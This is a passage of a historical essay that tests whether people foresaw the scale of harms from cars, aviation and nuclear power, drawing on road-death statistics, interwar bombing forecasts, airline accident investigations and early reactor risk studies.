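Road crashes killed an estimated 1.16 million people in 2025, according to the World Health Organization's *Road deaths fall by 21% globally but stronger action is needed* (2026). Deaths relative to population have fallen by 21% since 2011, but iRAP's *WHO new data* reports that the number of deaths fell by only 9%, while the world added more than a billion vehicles. The Global Burden of Disease study has a higher estimate of 1.34 million deaths in 2023, reported in Adhiambo's *Road crashes kill 1.34 million, injure 51 million globally annually* (2026). The two estimates differ by more than four times the annual US road toll, so nobody knows the global number very precisely.

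Patrick Miner and colleagues estimated in *Car harm* (2024) that cars have killed 60 to 80 million people since their invention, counting deaths from air pollution as well as crashes.

American records go back far enough to show how the danger of cars changed. The figures up to 1972 come from the federal historical series, and the later ones from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), with miles driven calculated from deaths and death rates.

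| Year | Deaths | Deaths per 100 million vehicle miles | Miles driven |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1921 | about 13,250 | 24.1 | 55 billion |
| 1966 | about 50,900 | 5.5 | 926 billion |
| 1972 | about 54,600 | 4.3 | 1.26 trillion |
| 2024 | 39,254 | 1.19 | 3.30 trillion |
| 2025 (estimate) | 36,640 | 1.10 | 3.33 trillion |

Annual road deaths in the United States roughly quadrupled between 1921 and 1972. Each mile became more than five times safer, but Americans drove 23 times as many miles. In 1921 they drove 55 billion miles at 24.1 deaths per 100 million miles, which works out to about 13,250 deaths. In 1972 they drove 1.26 trillion miles at a rate of 4.33, or about 54,600 deaths.

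NHTSA (2026) ranked the 2025 rate as the second lowest in recorded history. Its records start in 1975, but earlier rates were all much higher, so the ranking holds for the longer period too. Potter, in *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History*, reports a rate of 1.02 for the first half of 2026, with 16,750 deaths. Progress has not been steady, however. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate* gives a rate of 1.08 for 2014, slightly lower than the 2025 rate.

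Other countries have had very different records. In the decade to 2021, road deaths fell by 36% in WHO's European region and rose by 17% in its African region. About 90% of fatal crashes now happen in poorer countries, according to *Rich countries have cut road deaths by more than 30%* (Stobbe, 2026). The claim that societies kept the car and made it safe applies mostly to rich countries. Poorer countries could copy seat belts and road designs that others had developed after many deaths, yet many still have rising death tolls.

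### Which harms did people foresee?

People correctly foresaw that fast vehicles would hit pedestrians, that heavy ones would break up roads, and that cabmen and horse breeders would lose their trade.

Early critics were much worse at judging the size of the dangers. They overestimated the danger from frightened horses and had almost no idea how many people would die in collisions. No forecast from before the First World War seems to have come anywhere near the eventual death toll. I don't think this was due to complacency about the car itself, which was far deadlier per mile than a modern one.

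Anyone making such a forecast needed to predict both how far people would drive and how dangerous each mile would be. In 2024, 39,254 people died on American roads. A forecaster who correctly predicted how far Americans would drive that year but assumed the 1921 death rate per mile would have predicted almost 800,000 deaths, about twenty times too many. One who correctly predicted the 2024 death rate but assumed Americans would drive only as far as they did in 1921 would have predicted about 650 deaths, about a sixtieth of the actual number.

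Smog and climate change were not on anyone's list. The 1896 Act did regulate exhaust, but it required only that light vehicles emit no smoke or "visible vapour", and most of what later proved harmful is invisible. In the early 1950s the chemist Arie Haagen-Smit showed that sunlight turns car exhaust into the smog that was troubling Los Angeles. The Swedish scientist Svante Arrhenius had calculated in 1896, the year of the British Act, that more carbon dioxide would warm the planet, but he was thinking of coal. (Lead in petrol was different, because doctors warned about it at the time.)

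The effect on cities is harder to classify. The speakers of 1896 did not discuss it. By 1922 an American engineering journal had foreseen the change and was presenting it as the solution, calling for "a radical revision of our conception of what a city street is for" in a passage that Norton quotes.

The best-known forecast from the age of the horse was probably never made. In the usual version, *The Times* of London predicted in 1894 that manure would bury the city's streets nine feet deep within fifty years, and then the car solved the problem. Nobody has produced the article. A 2004 essay by the historian Stephen Davies did much to popularize the story. Manure was a real nuisance, and removing it was one of the car's benefits, but the story is not evidence that people at the time made foolish predictions.

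### What made driving safer, and why so late?

Most of the fall in the American death rate came before the federal government regulated the design of cars. Between 1921 and 1966 the rate dropped from 24.1 to 5.5, as cities put up traffic lights, engineers improved roads, drivers gained experience and hospitals got better at treating injuries. Pedestrians also began keeping out of the street. Fewer children died when parents stopped letting them play there, which appears in the statistics as an improvement in safety even though the children had lost a place to play.

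In *Dangerous Instrumentality*, the anthropologist Jain (2004) writes that lawsuits over defective products were the only check on car design until the 1960s, and a weak one. In a 1907 case from Atlanta, a mother whose nine-year-old son had been killed by a car argued that the law should treat cars like dynamite or ferocious animals, making owners liable for any harm their cars did. American courts instead came to treat cars as ordinary objects that were harmless unless driven badly. Inventors had patented safety features, but carmakers had little legal reason to use them as long as courts blamed crashes on drivers.

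Ralph Nader attacked this view in his 1965 book *Unsafe at Any Speed*. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) credits him with recasting car safety as a responsibility shared across society, including by manufacturers. In September 1966 Congress passed a law that let the government set safety standards for new cars. Seat belts became compulsory equipment in 1968, but no state made people wear them until New York did in 1984. States raised the drinking age to 21 during the 1980s and later lowered the legal alcohol limit for drivers.

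In 2015 Charles Kahane, a statistician at NHTSA, estimated that vehicle safety technologies had saved 613,501 lives between 1960 and 2012, more than half of them through seat belts. Such estimates assume that people would have driven the same way without the equipment. The economist Sam Peltzman had disputed that assumption in 1975, arguing that better-protected drivers take more risks and endanger pedestrians. Another reason to doubt the effect of regulation is that the death rate fell faster before the 1966 law than after it, by about 3.3% a year from 1921 to 1966 and only about 2.7% a year from then until 2025. But the easy improvements probably came first, and the rate had been rising in the five years before the law and might have kept rising without new measures.

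By the National Safety Council's count, the millionth American died on the roads in December 1951, almost fifteen years before Congress acted. The total had reached about 1.6 million when it did. People did correct the car's harms as they appeared, as the argument from precedent says, but they took two generations to start making the car itself safer.

### Was the car worth it?

In *Autonomy and Automobility*, the philosopher Lomasky (1997) observes that Americans vote overwhelmingly for the car "with their tires". He concedes that critics can object that people have to drive where there are no buses and no shops within walking distance. Drivers who each act sensibly may also end up worse off together because of the traffic and fumes they create. He therefore rests his case on the argument that people need to be able to move about to direct their own lives, and that the car greatly extends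 this ability. It also serves other freedoms, such as choosing one's friends, work and place of worship. In his view, critics must therefore show that the car's harms outweigh this good as well as its everyday usefulness.

This is a good reason to value cars, but pedestrians' freedom to direct their own lives matters too. According to the WHO, more than half of the people killed on the world's roads are pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists. A child who can no longer cross the street alone has lost some of the freedom that Lomasky values, and he would have to subtract that loss from the driver's gain.

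A rough calculation shows how large the benefits of driving must be to outweigh the deaths. American transport officials value preventing one death at about $13 million. At the 2024 rate, deaths cost about 15 cents for every mile driven, so the average mile would have to be worth at least that much more to people than their next best way of travelling, after they had paid for the car and the fuel. Many trips probably pass this test. At the 1921 rate, deaths would cost more than $3 a mile, and few trips would be worth that much, so the trade-off people defend today is far better than the one people accepted then. Neither figure includes injuries or pollution, and Americans in 1921 were much poorer and would have put a lower price on safety.

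People seem to have wanted fast cars before they depended on them. According to Smithsonian magazine, very few city dwellers needed a car in the 1920s, and daily driving was uncommon until the 1950s. Yet 87% of the voters in Cincinnati rejected even a cap of 25 miles an hour. They had heard much more from one side than the other, and the children dying in the streets had no vote. Some critics think that society keeps the car only because it is entrenched, meaning so built into daily life that it is very hard to withdraw. Even Lomasky agrees that giving up cars would take "a radical reengineering of America", but entrenchment cannot explain the Cincinnati vote.

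That is evidence that the car was worth having, but much weaker evidence that so many deaths were necessary, because seat belts and stronger car bodies would have barely reduced the mobility people wanted. Cincinnati's voters were choosing between fast cars and slow ones, and nobody offered them a fast car that was safer in a crash.

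## What did early critics fear about aircraft, and what happened?

Zuckerberg and LeCun were thinking only of crashes when they used aviation as a precedent. Politicians between the world wars worried far more about bombing, and some publicly wondered whether the world would be better off if nobody had learned to fly.

### Baldwin and the abolition of flying

Stanley Baldwin led the Conservatives, the largest party in Britain's coalition government. In a House of Commons debate on disarmament on 10 November 1932, he said that no power on earth could protect the man in the street from being bombed, because "the bomber will always get through". He argued that bombers would fly at 20,000 feet or higher, so the defenders of one large town would have to search tens or hundreds of cubic miles of air, perhaps full of cloud. He said the only defence was to kill the enemy's women and children faster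 than the enemy killed one's own.

Baldwin then rejected the usual remedies. He argued that if governments made aircraft smaller, scientists would make bombs smaller and more powerful. If governments promised not to bomb civilians, they would break the promise, because munitions factories stood in towns and a desperate country uses whatever weapons it has. Only abolishing flying would achieve complete air disarmament, and according to Hansard (1932) he called that impossible: "We have never known mankind go back on a new invention." He predicted that the next war would wipe out European civilisation and that air power would do the most damage.

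Eight days after Baldwin's speech, *The Spectator* (1932) was still asking whether he intended to propose abolishing flying, which he did not. The historian Brett Holman, who transcribed the speech for his blog Airminded (2007), thinks Baldwin had a slender hope that countries could abolish their air forces and put civil aviation under international control.

Baldwin's own speech does not fully support his remark about inventions. A few minutes later he told the House that he knew of at least three inventions, "potent to a degree and inhuman", that had been proposed for use in the First World War but never used. He also expected poison gas to fall on cities despite the treaty against it. Britain and Germany both held stocks of gas throughout the Second World War, but neither dropped it on the other's cities, probably more from fear of retaliation than because of the treaty.

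### Attempts to ban bombing

Governments first tried to ban bombing from the air when they had few means of doing it. In July 1899, delegates at The Hague agreed not to launch projectiles or explosives from balloons, or by similar new methods, for five years. *Declaration (IV,1)* applied only to wars between countries that had accepted it, and it ceased to apply once a country that hadn't accepted it joined the war. The ban expired in September 1905, less than two years after the Wright brothers' first powered flight.

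By then aircraft were improving and the great powers had grown more reserved, according to a commentary on the *Hague Declaration (XIV) on Explosives from Balloons, 1907*. *The Peace Convention*, a cable report from The Hague, records that thirty countries voted in committee to renew the ban, five, including France and Russia, voted against, and nine abstained. Britain and the United States were the only great powers to ratify the new version. It was to last until a third peace conference, which never met, so it is formally still in force.

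The Disarmament Conference that opened at Geneva in 1932 discussed much more ambitious plans, but anyone could turn an airliner into a bomber. According to the League of Nations' *Memorandum Relating to the French Delegation's Proposals* (1932), the conference's air commission had agreed that abolishing air forces depended on stopping countries from using civil aircraft for war. In the most radical proposals, which Waqar Zaidi describes in *Technological Internationalism and World Order* (2021), the League would have taken over existing airlines and air forces and run them itself.

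Each of the large powers had an interest to protect. In February 1933 Anthony Eden, for Britain, warned of "stark tragedy" if nobody regulated aviation, and the American delegate replied that his country's geography made the proposed control neither feasible nor desirable (*Regulation of Aviation*). A month later Baldwin told the Commons that international control must not hamper the fullest development of flying (Hansard (1933)). In May Britain proposed to abolish bombing except for police purposes in outlying regions, which in practice meant its empire. The exception drew an outcry, and the newspaper report *To Abolish Bombing* included the sarcastic question of why remote regions should enjoy fruits of civilisation that people nearer the capital had to do without.

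Germany walked out of the conference that October. In 1934 the conference's president took a last scheme to Paris, which added another exception, for bombing submarines. Time magazine reported that the French foreign minister, whose country had bombers within four hours of Berlin, was unimpressed. By July 1934 Baldwin was asking for a bigger air force. He now said that some bombers would still get through, but that a strong defence could make an enemy wonder whether the attack was worth it (Airminded's *It's that quote again — II*). In June 1935 Eden told the Commons that pressing for new talks would serve no useful purpose for the time being (Hansard (1935)).

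So aviation never went through the test that premise 2 of the argument from precedent describes. Baldwin mentioned abolishing flight only to dismiss it, and the plans at Geneva would have let people keep flying, in aircraft under international control. The plans failed because the same machines could carry passengers or bombs, and because rivals could not agree on what each should give up. Neither reason has much to do with whether the benefits of flying were worth the danger.

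### What British officials expected bombs to do

Baldwin's speech reflected an official estimate that each ton of bombs would kill or injure fifty people. Richard Titmuss traced the estimate's history in *The Expected Consequences*, a chapter of his official history *Problems of Social Policy* (1950). In sixteen night raids on London in 1917 and 1918, aeroplanes dropped an estimated 21 tons of bombs, killing 270 people and injuring 818. That makes 52 casualties per ton, which the Air Staff rounded to fifty in 1924.

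The figure of fifty casualties per ton was less reliable than it looked. A direct hit on one printing works accounted for 123 of the casualties. British anti-aircraft shells caused another 130, and 28 people died or were hurt in a rush for a shelter. A separate official history gives a higher weight of bombs, about 24.5 tons. Using that tonnage and excluding the casualties from the shells and the rush gives 38 per ton. But whenever the Air Staff raised its estimate of the tonnage Germany could drop, officials multiplied the new tonnage by fifty. By 1937, most senior people in the civil departments did not know where the fifty came from.

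That year a government committee assumed that an attack would last sixty days, kill 600,000 people and injure 1.2 million. The Home Office considered mass burials, because coffins would have needed 20 million square feet of timber a month. Eminent psychiatrists suggested that mental casualties might outnumber physical ones by three to one. In April 1939 the Ministry of Health sent out a million burial forms.

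The Home Office raised its estimate to 72 casualties per ton of bombs after 42 tons reportedly caused 3,000 casualties in Barcelona in March 1938. About six months later, it received data covering nearly the whole of the Spanish war, which showed that 730 tons had fallen on the city and caused an average of 17.2 casualties per ton. Titmuss could not tell from the files whether anyone had taken notice of the lower figure.

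The neglected number turned out to be about right. In another chapter, *Arithmetic of Stress*, Titmuss calculated that each ton of high explosive dropped on a large British city in the night raids of 1940 and 1941 caused fifteen to twenty casualties, most of them slight injuries. Air attack killed about 60,000 British civilians in the whole war, a tenth of what the committee had expected in two months. The Germans also dropped less than planners had feared. Piloted aircraft dropped about 9,300 tons on London in more than five years, whereas the Air Staff had thought close to 10,000 tons possible in a fortnight. In Airminded's *The expected holocaust* (2008), Holman combined the most pessimistic official assumptions and found that the imagined attack was roughly a hundred times as intense as the worst month of the Blitz.

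The forecasts led the government to build shelters and move children out of the cities, and Titmuss thought these measures might explain part of the gap between the forecasts and what happened. He attributed the rest to poor research, uncritical use of old evidence and an inflated idea of German strength. The predicted mass panic never came. But officials had paid little attention to homelessness, and its scale surprised them. Bombs drove thirty-five people from their homes for every civilian who died.

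### Hamburg, Dresden, Tokyo and the atomic bombs

Cities outside Britain fared much worse. Seven raids on Hamburg in the summer of 1943 killed more than 40,000 civilians, most of them in firestorms (*The Police President of Hamburg Reports on the Hamburg Firestorm* (1943)). A commission of historians put the death toll in Dresden at 18,000, and no higher than 25,000, while far-right groups have claimed up to half a million (The Local, *Historians lower death toll in Dresden bombing* (2008)).

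The table compares the British forecast with what happened. The figures for Germany combine deaths and injuries from *Strategic Bombing Surveys* with the tonnage from the United States Strategic Bombing Survey. The figures for individual raids on Japan come from *The Effects of Atomic Bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki*.

| | Tons of bombs | People killed | Killed and injured per ton |
|---|---|---|---|
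| British forecast, 1937–38 | varied | 600,000 in 60 days | 50 to 72 |
| Large British cities, night raids, 1940–41 | — | 4 to 5 per ton | 15 to 20 |
| Germany, whole war | 1,360,000 | about 300,000 | 0.8 |
| Tokyo, 9–10 March 1945 | 1,667 | 83,600 | 111 |
| Average of 93 raids on Japanese cities | 1,129 | 1,850 | 3.3 |
| Hiroshima | one atomic bomb | 70,000 to 80,000 | — |

The casualty rate in Tokyo that night was one and a half times the most pessimistic British estimate, but it was exceptional. Five weeks later American bombers dropped a heavier load on the same city, 2,120 tons, and killed 2,459 people (*Perdition*). Planners could not have predicted both raids using any fixed number of casualties per ton, and even fifteen per ton would have been far too high for the average raid. The planners of the 1930s were closer to the truth when they imagined that a great city could lose tens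 of thousands of people in a night.

The atomic bomb also made the forecast death toll possible. After studying the damage in Japan, the British Mission to Japan estimated that one such bomb would kill about 50,000 people in an average British city. At that rate, a dozen would have killed the 600,000 people forecast in 1937, and in far less than sixty days. Baldwin was wrong that the coming war would destroy European civilisation, but within thirteen years of his speech, a weapon that he and his advisers had not foreseen, based on a process they had not known about, made his fear reasonable.

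Bombing also improved through trial and error. Until March 1945 American crews over Japan flew at around 30,000 feet, and fewer than a tenth of their bombs hit the target area. Their commanders then switched to night attacks with incendiaries from about 7,000 feet, starting with the Tokyo raid. Experience made aircraft better at whatever their users wanted, which for airlines was carrying passengers safely. The history of aviation is therefore weaker evidence than people usually assume that experience makes a technology safer.

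Air attacks killed about 690,000 people in Britain, Germany and Japan during the Second World War, several times as many as have ever died in airliner crashes. Anyone who defends premise 3 by saying that aviation's benefits outweighed its harms ought to count these deaths. One can reply that armies would have killed many of these people by other means, or that air power shortened the war, but the safety record of airlines has no bearing on either argument.

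### From the airmail to the airliner

The risk of crashes was obvious from experience. About one in seven of the pilots in Wittasek's airmail figures died. Airmail pilots flew in open cockpits with few instruments, and in July 1919 they went on strike after the Post Office dismissed two men who had refused to take off in fog. When the US Army took over the mail for a few months in 1934, about a dozen of its airmen died, largely because the Army, unlike the airlines, had not trained them to fly at night and in bad weather.

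Crashes were bad for airlines' business. *Aviation returns to the 1930s*, by the aviation consultancy CAPA, describes safety as the biggest obstacle to the growth of early air travel. Carmakers could sell cars that endangered pedestrians because pedestrians weren't their customers, but a plane crash killed the airline's own passengers, and people who saw the news coverage took the train instead.

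In *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*, Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues (2025) put the chance of a fatal crash per departure in the United States or Canada at 1 in 25,000 in 1959. They put the recent figure for the United States and the European Union at 1 in 29 million, more than a thousandfold improvement. The comparison is a little unfair because in 1959 jet airliners had only just entered service in North America and made few flights. Eguiluz and colleagues credit increasingly strict regulation, but reliable jet engines and better radar would have saved many lives under almost any rules.

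In a 2024 study of airline safety, Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra used a measure that is easier to interpret, the number of passenger boardings worldwide for each passenger killed in a crash or an attack.

| Period | Boardings per passenger death |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 350,000 |
| 1978–1987 | 750,000 |
| 1988–1997 | 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million |
| 2008–2017 | 7.9 million |
| 2018–2022 | 13.7 million |

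The risk roughly halved every decade, and then fell faster. As with cars, the gains have been uneven. Barnett and Reig Torra found that passengers in the least safe group of countries faced more than thirty times the risk of those in the safest group. Some years are also worse than others. The International Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body, counted seven fatal accidents and 244 deaths on board among 40.6 million flights in 2024. In 2025, two crashes alone, in Washington and Ahmedabad, killed more than 300 people.

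### How airlines learn from a crash

The process that brought the risk down works roughly like this:

1. **Recovery.** Investigators collect the wreckage, and since the 1960s usually the flight recorders too.
2. **Independent investigation.** A body that neither built nor operated the aircraft looks for the cause. Under international rules dating from 1951, its purpose is to prevent accidents and not to assign blame, so witnesses have less reason to hide mistakes.
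3. **Publication.** The investigators publish the cause, and rival manufacturers and airlines can read it.
4. **Mandatory repair.** A regulator orders every operator of the model to fix the fault, and can ground any aircraft that has not had the work done.
5. **Incident reports.** Crews report near misses, so that others can learn from them without a crash.

American pilots got a regular way to share warnings across airlines only after a fatal crash. In December 1974 a TWA crew misunderstood an approach clearance and flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing 92 people. A United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake six weeks earlier. United had warned its own pilots but had no regular way of warning pilots at other airlines. In 1976 NASA began running a confidential reporting system for all American pilots.

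The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, shows how the earlier steps work and how they can go wrong. It began carrying passengers in May 1952. A year later one broke up in a thunderstorm near Calcutta, killing 43 people, and the inquiry blamed the weather. On 10 January 1954 another fell into the sea off Elba with 35 people on board. The airline stopped flying its Comets, and engineers made dozens of modifications to deal with every cause they could think of, but none fixed the real fault. Flights resumed on 23 March. Sixteen days later a third Comet broke up near Naples, killing 21 people.

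The British government then withdrew the Comet's certificate. The sea off Naples was too deep for salvage, but the Royal Navy raised most of the wreckage from near Elba. At Farnborough, government scientists put a whole Comet fuselage in a tank of water and pumped the pressure up and down to imitate flights. After the equivalent of about 3,000 flights, it burst from a crack at the corner of a window. The metal had failed from fatigue, which is weakening caused by repeated loads that are each too small to break it. The aircraft that crashed near Elba had made about 1,290 flights.

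De Havilland had tested for this, putting a section of cabin through some 18,000 pressure cycles without failure, far more than a Comet would make in years of service. But its engineers had first loaded the same section well beyond normal pressure to test its strength, and the overload had made the metal around the windows more resistant to fatigue than it was in the aircraft they sold. LeCun is right that nobody sells tickets for an untested jet, but the Comet's test was misleading, and this was discovered only because of the crashes.

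The inquiry published its findings in 1955, while Boeing and Douglas were developing their own jets. A redesigned Comet entered service in 1958, a few weeks before the Boeing 707, which soon outsold it. So the industry learned a lot from the accidents, but de Havilland, which had taken the risk of going first, benefited little.

### A crash every week

By the 1990s the danger was that traffic would grow faster than safety improved. In 1997 a White House commission under Vice President Al Gore cited a Boeing projection that, unless the accident rate fell, an airliner would crash somewhere in the world almost every week by 2015. The commission called for cutting the fatal accident rate by 80% within ten years.

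American regulators, manufacturers, airlines and unions formed a joint team, which ranked the causes of past accidents by how many people they had killed and started with the worst. In one of the deadliest kinds of accident, crews in full control of a sound aircraft flew it into the ground. Regulators required airlines to install a device that compares the aircraft's position with a map of the terrain and warns the crew in time to climb. Airlines also began to pool data from routine flights so that analysts could find risky approaches before they led to a crash. By the team's own calculation, the risk of death on American airlines fell by 83% within about a decade.

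At 2024 traffic levels, one crash a week would have meant about 1.3 crashes per million flights, but the actual rate of fatal accidents was 0.17. The projection was conditional, and people acted to prevent the outcome it described, so it was not a false alarm. But the risk per boarding had already been falling for decades when the commission met, and it would probably have fallen somewhat further without the commission.

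### The DC-10 and the 737 MAX

The Comet's engineers did not know what was wrong with it. In two later cases people knew, and passengers died anyway.

In June 1972 the rear cargo door of a McDonnell Douglas DC-10 blew off over Windsor, Ontario. Baggage handlers could force the door's handle shut even when the latches had not engaged. The sudden loss of pressure in the cargo hold made part of the cabin floor collapse onto the control cables, but the aircraft was lightly loaded and the crew landed it. Everyone survived, and investigators had an intact aircraft to examine. They recommended changing the door and adding vents to the floor. An engineer at Convair, the subcontractor that built the fuselage, wrote in an internal memo that doors would come open again and that he expected this to destroy aircraft. His superiors did not pass the warning on to McDonnell Douglas, partly because they feared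 having to pay for the repair.

Only the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can order the repairs that American investigators recommend. Its head instead agreed informally with the manufacturer that the company would ask airlines to make the changes. On 3 March 1974 the door of a Turkish Airlines DC-10 came off near Paris, the floor collapsed, and all 346 people on board died. Factory records listed the door as modified, but workers had not finished the modification. After the crash, the FAA made the repairs compulsory.

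Boeing's 737 MAX had software that pushed the nose down when it detected too steep a climb, and it relied on a single sensor. Boeing had left the software out of the pilots' manuals. On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered the software on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, and 189 people died. Within about ten days Boeing and the FAA sent pilots instructions for dealing with such a failure. In December FAA analysts estimated that, without a repair, the fault would cause about fifteen more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. On 10 March 2019 the same fault brought down an Ethiopian Airlines flight and killed 157 people, bringing the total for the two crashes to 346.

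The delay is hard to blame on ignorance, because the FAA had an estimate of the danger and judged that pilots could manage it for a few months. Grounding the MAX would have been expensive for Boeing and its customers, but it was clearly possible. Regulators around the world grounded it within days of the second crash, and kept it out of service for twenty months in the United States and longer in some other countries. Airlines had fewer than 400 of the aircraft and could mostly fly their passengers on other planes.

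## How good were the early forecasts of nuclear accidents?

Airlines learned from thousands of crashes, but the nuclear industry had few serious accidents in its early decades. Nobody wanted to wait for more, so officials tried to calculate how often reactors would fail and how many people would die. No comparable forecasts exist for the early years of cars or airliners. Nuclear power is therefore the best of the three cases for testing whether people could foresee how large a danger would be, as well as what kind.

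The fuel in a reactor keeps giving off heat after operators stop the chain reaction, because the fragments of split uranium atoms keep decaying. If cooling fails for long enough, the fuel overheats and melts (a core melt), releasing radioactive gases and particles into the containment, a nearly airtight building around the reactor. People outside receive almost no radiation unless the containment fails. If it does, the wind spreads the radioactive material, and people breathe it in, swallow it with milk and vegetables, or absorb radiation from the ground. A very large dose kills within weeks or months, while a smaller one slightly raises the chance of cancer decades later. A disaster therefore happens only if both cooling and containment fail, and the death toll also depends on the weather, how many people are nearby and how quickly they leave.

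### Worst cases on paper, 1957 and 1965

In 1957 Congress was deciding whether the government should insure reactor owners, and it wanted to know how bad an accident could be. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, asked Brookhaven National Laboratory to study the question. The resulting report, *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants* (WASH-740), considered a reactor producing 500 megawatts of heat, which was small by later standards.

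Brookhaven estimated that the worst of its three cases, a large release of radioactivity in very unfavourable conditions, would cause up to 3,400 deaths, 43,000 injuries and $7 billion in property damage (Walker, 1992, *Containing the Atom*). The scientists made an educated guess that the chance of a major accident was between one in 100,000 and one in a billion per reactor per year, and admitted that they had no dependable statistics to support it.

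In 1964 a congressman asked for an update of the 1957 study. Reactors had grown, so Brookhaven now considered one that produced 1,000 megawatts of electricity, five to ten times as much as the reactor in the earlier study. The scientists assumed that the core melted, the safety systems failed and the containment had a large hole in it. One working estimate was 45,000 deaths. Brookhaven soon decided to leave out casualty figures because they were very uncertain and would alarm people, but it still projected $17 billion in damage. Contamination could cover an area the size of Pennsylvania.

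These results put the AEC in an awkward position, because it needed a worst case bad enough to justify extending the government's insurance but not so bad that utilities would stop building reactors. Commissioner John Palfrey wanted to publish the results. According to Walker, he told his colleagues that they were treating the risk as small enough to impose on city dwellers but too large for the reactor makers to bear. The AEC instead sent Congress a two-page letter, and released the drafts only in 1973, when a lawyer for anti-nuclear groups threatened to sue.

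The AEC also asked a contractor, the Planning Research Corporation, to estimate the probability of a catastrophe. The firm had records of 1,500 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year) with no catastrophes. It was 95% confident that the chance of a catastrophe was no more than 1 in 500 per reactor-year. If the chance were 1 in 500, the probability of 1,500 reactor-years without a catastrophe would be (499/500)^1500, or about 5%. The record therefore made a chance much higher than 1 in 500 unlikely, but it could not distinguish 1 in 1,000 from 1 in a million.

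A second estimate relied heavily on expert judgment and ranged from one in 100 million to one in 10 quadrillion. Wellock (2021) points out in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* that even the highest of these probabilities meant a reactor running since the age of the dinosaurs might have had one accident. The AEC's own regulatory staff thought the estimates were useless.

### Rasmussen's one in 20,000

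In 1972 the AEC recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to try again with better methods. Sixty people worked on the project over three years, at a cost of about $4 million. By the time they finished, Congress had broken up the AEC, so the results appeared as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also known as WASH-1400 or the Rasmussen report. It was the first full probabilistic risk assessment, a method that estimates the chance of an accident by combining the failure rates of a system's parts. The team worked roughly as follows:

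1. They chose a starting event, such as a burst pipe or a power cut.
2. They drew an event tree, which branches at each safety system according to whether it works or fails.
3. For each system they drew a fault tree, working backwards from its failure to the pumps, valves, relays and human mistakes that could cause it.
4. They put in failure rates, largely from industrial records, multiplied along each branch, and added up the branches that ended in a core melt.
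5. They combined each type of release with different weather and different numbers of people nearby, in 140,000 combinations.

The estimated chance of a core melt was 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, with an upper bound of about 1 in 3,300. For the 100 reactors that the United States expected to have by 1980, this meant a 1 in 200 chance of a core melt each year. Most core melts would kill nobody, because the containment would hold back most of the radioactivity. The worst accident in the calculations would kill 3,300 people within about a year. Its estimated chance was one in a billion per reactor-year, so about one core melt in 50,000 would be that bad.

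Many experts had expected a core melt to be a one-in-a-million event. Wellock writes that Rasmussen expected to confirm this, and that the figure of 1 in 17,000 in his 1974 draft was a revelation. Regulators had concentrated on the sudden rupture of a very large pipe, but Rasmussen's team found that small leaks, human errors and routine shutdowns that went wrong were much more likely to cause a core melt.

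Most readers saw only the official safety study's executive summary, which was more reassuring. It put the chance that an accident at any of 100 reactors would kill 1,000 people at one in a million per year, about the same as the chance that a meteorite would. It also cautioned against multiplying the accident rate by 1,000 to predict what would happen if the country had 1,000 reactors in 2000, because experience with cars and aircraft showed that accidents per unit fall as people build more of them.

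### When failures are not independent

Suppose a reactor loses outside power once every five years and then depends on two backup pumps, each of which fails to start once in 100 attempts. If the failures are independent, both pumps will fail once in 10,000 attempts, and the reactor will lose its cooling about once in 50,000 years. A third pump would make that once in 5 million years.

Now suppose that 5% of each pump's failures have a cause that disables all the pumps at once, such as a technician who leaves every valve shut after a test. This shared cause occurs once in 2,000 attempts. With two pumps, the reactor then loses its cooling about once in 8,500 years, six times as often as it would without the shared cause. Adding a third pump improves this only to about once in 10,000 years. An engineer who overlooked the shared cause would underestimate the risk with three pumps by a factor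 of 500, and the error would grow with every pump added.

General Electric made this kind of mistake in a dispute that began in 1969. It put the chance that a reactor would fail to shut down when needed at less than one in 400 trillion. Stephen Hanauer, an AEC adviser, called this "nonsense", according to Wellock. An independent consultant, E. P. Epler, had suggested that shutdown systems fail about once in a thousand attempts. A single manufacturing defect had already disabled the shutdown relays at a West German reactor.

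Human error has a similar effect. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a fault might leave a valve closed about once in 10,000 demands, but in some circumstances an operator would forget to open it once in 100. A pump that is shut down for maintenance one hour a week is unavailable 0.6% of the time, however well it is built. Early calculations often left out human error and maintenance, which is partly why their results were so low.

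Rasmussen's team included failures that disable several parts at once. As a check, they treated groups of similar parts as though one failure would disable the whole group, and found that the results barely changed. But they could do this only for combinations they had thought of. In March 1975, as they were finishing, a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama held a candle near some cables to look for air leaks and started a fire that disabled much of the emergency cooling for one reactor. The operators improvised and kept the core covered. So people can cause accidents that are missing from the trees, and can also stop some that the team counted as unavoidable.

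A later critic, the risk analyst Woody Epstein, argues in *Unexampled Events, Resilience, and PRA* that testing removes the common failures first, so the accidents that remain in a well-run plant tend to come from rare combinations, which are also the hardest to list. He adds that modern reactor models have become too large for anyone to review properly, though he still thinks building the models teaches engineers a lot about a plant.

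### The Lewis review and Three Mile Island

In 1977 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission asked a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to assess Rasmussen's work. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, praised the method but could not tell whether the core-melt figure was too high or too low. They were sure its error bounds were too narrow, and said such bounds were in general "greatly understated". They were not convinced that fires and earthquakes added little to the risk. They also complained that regulators had done too little about small leaks and human error, although Rasmussen had shown how much these mattered.

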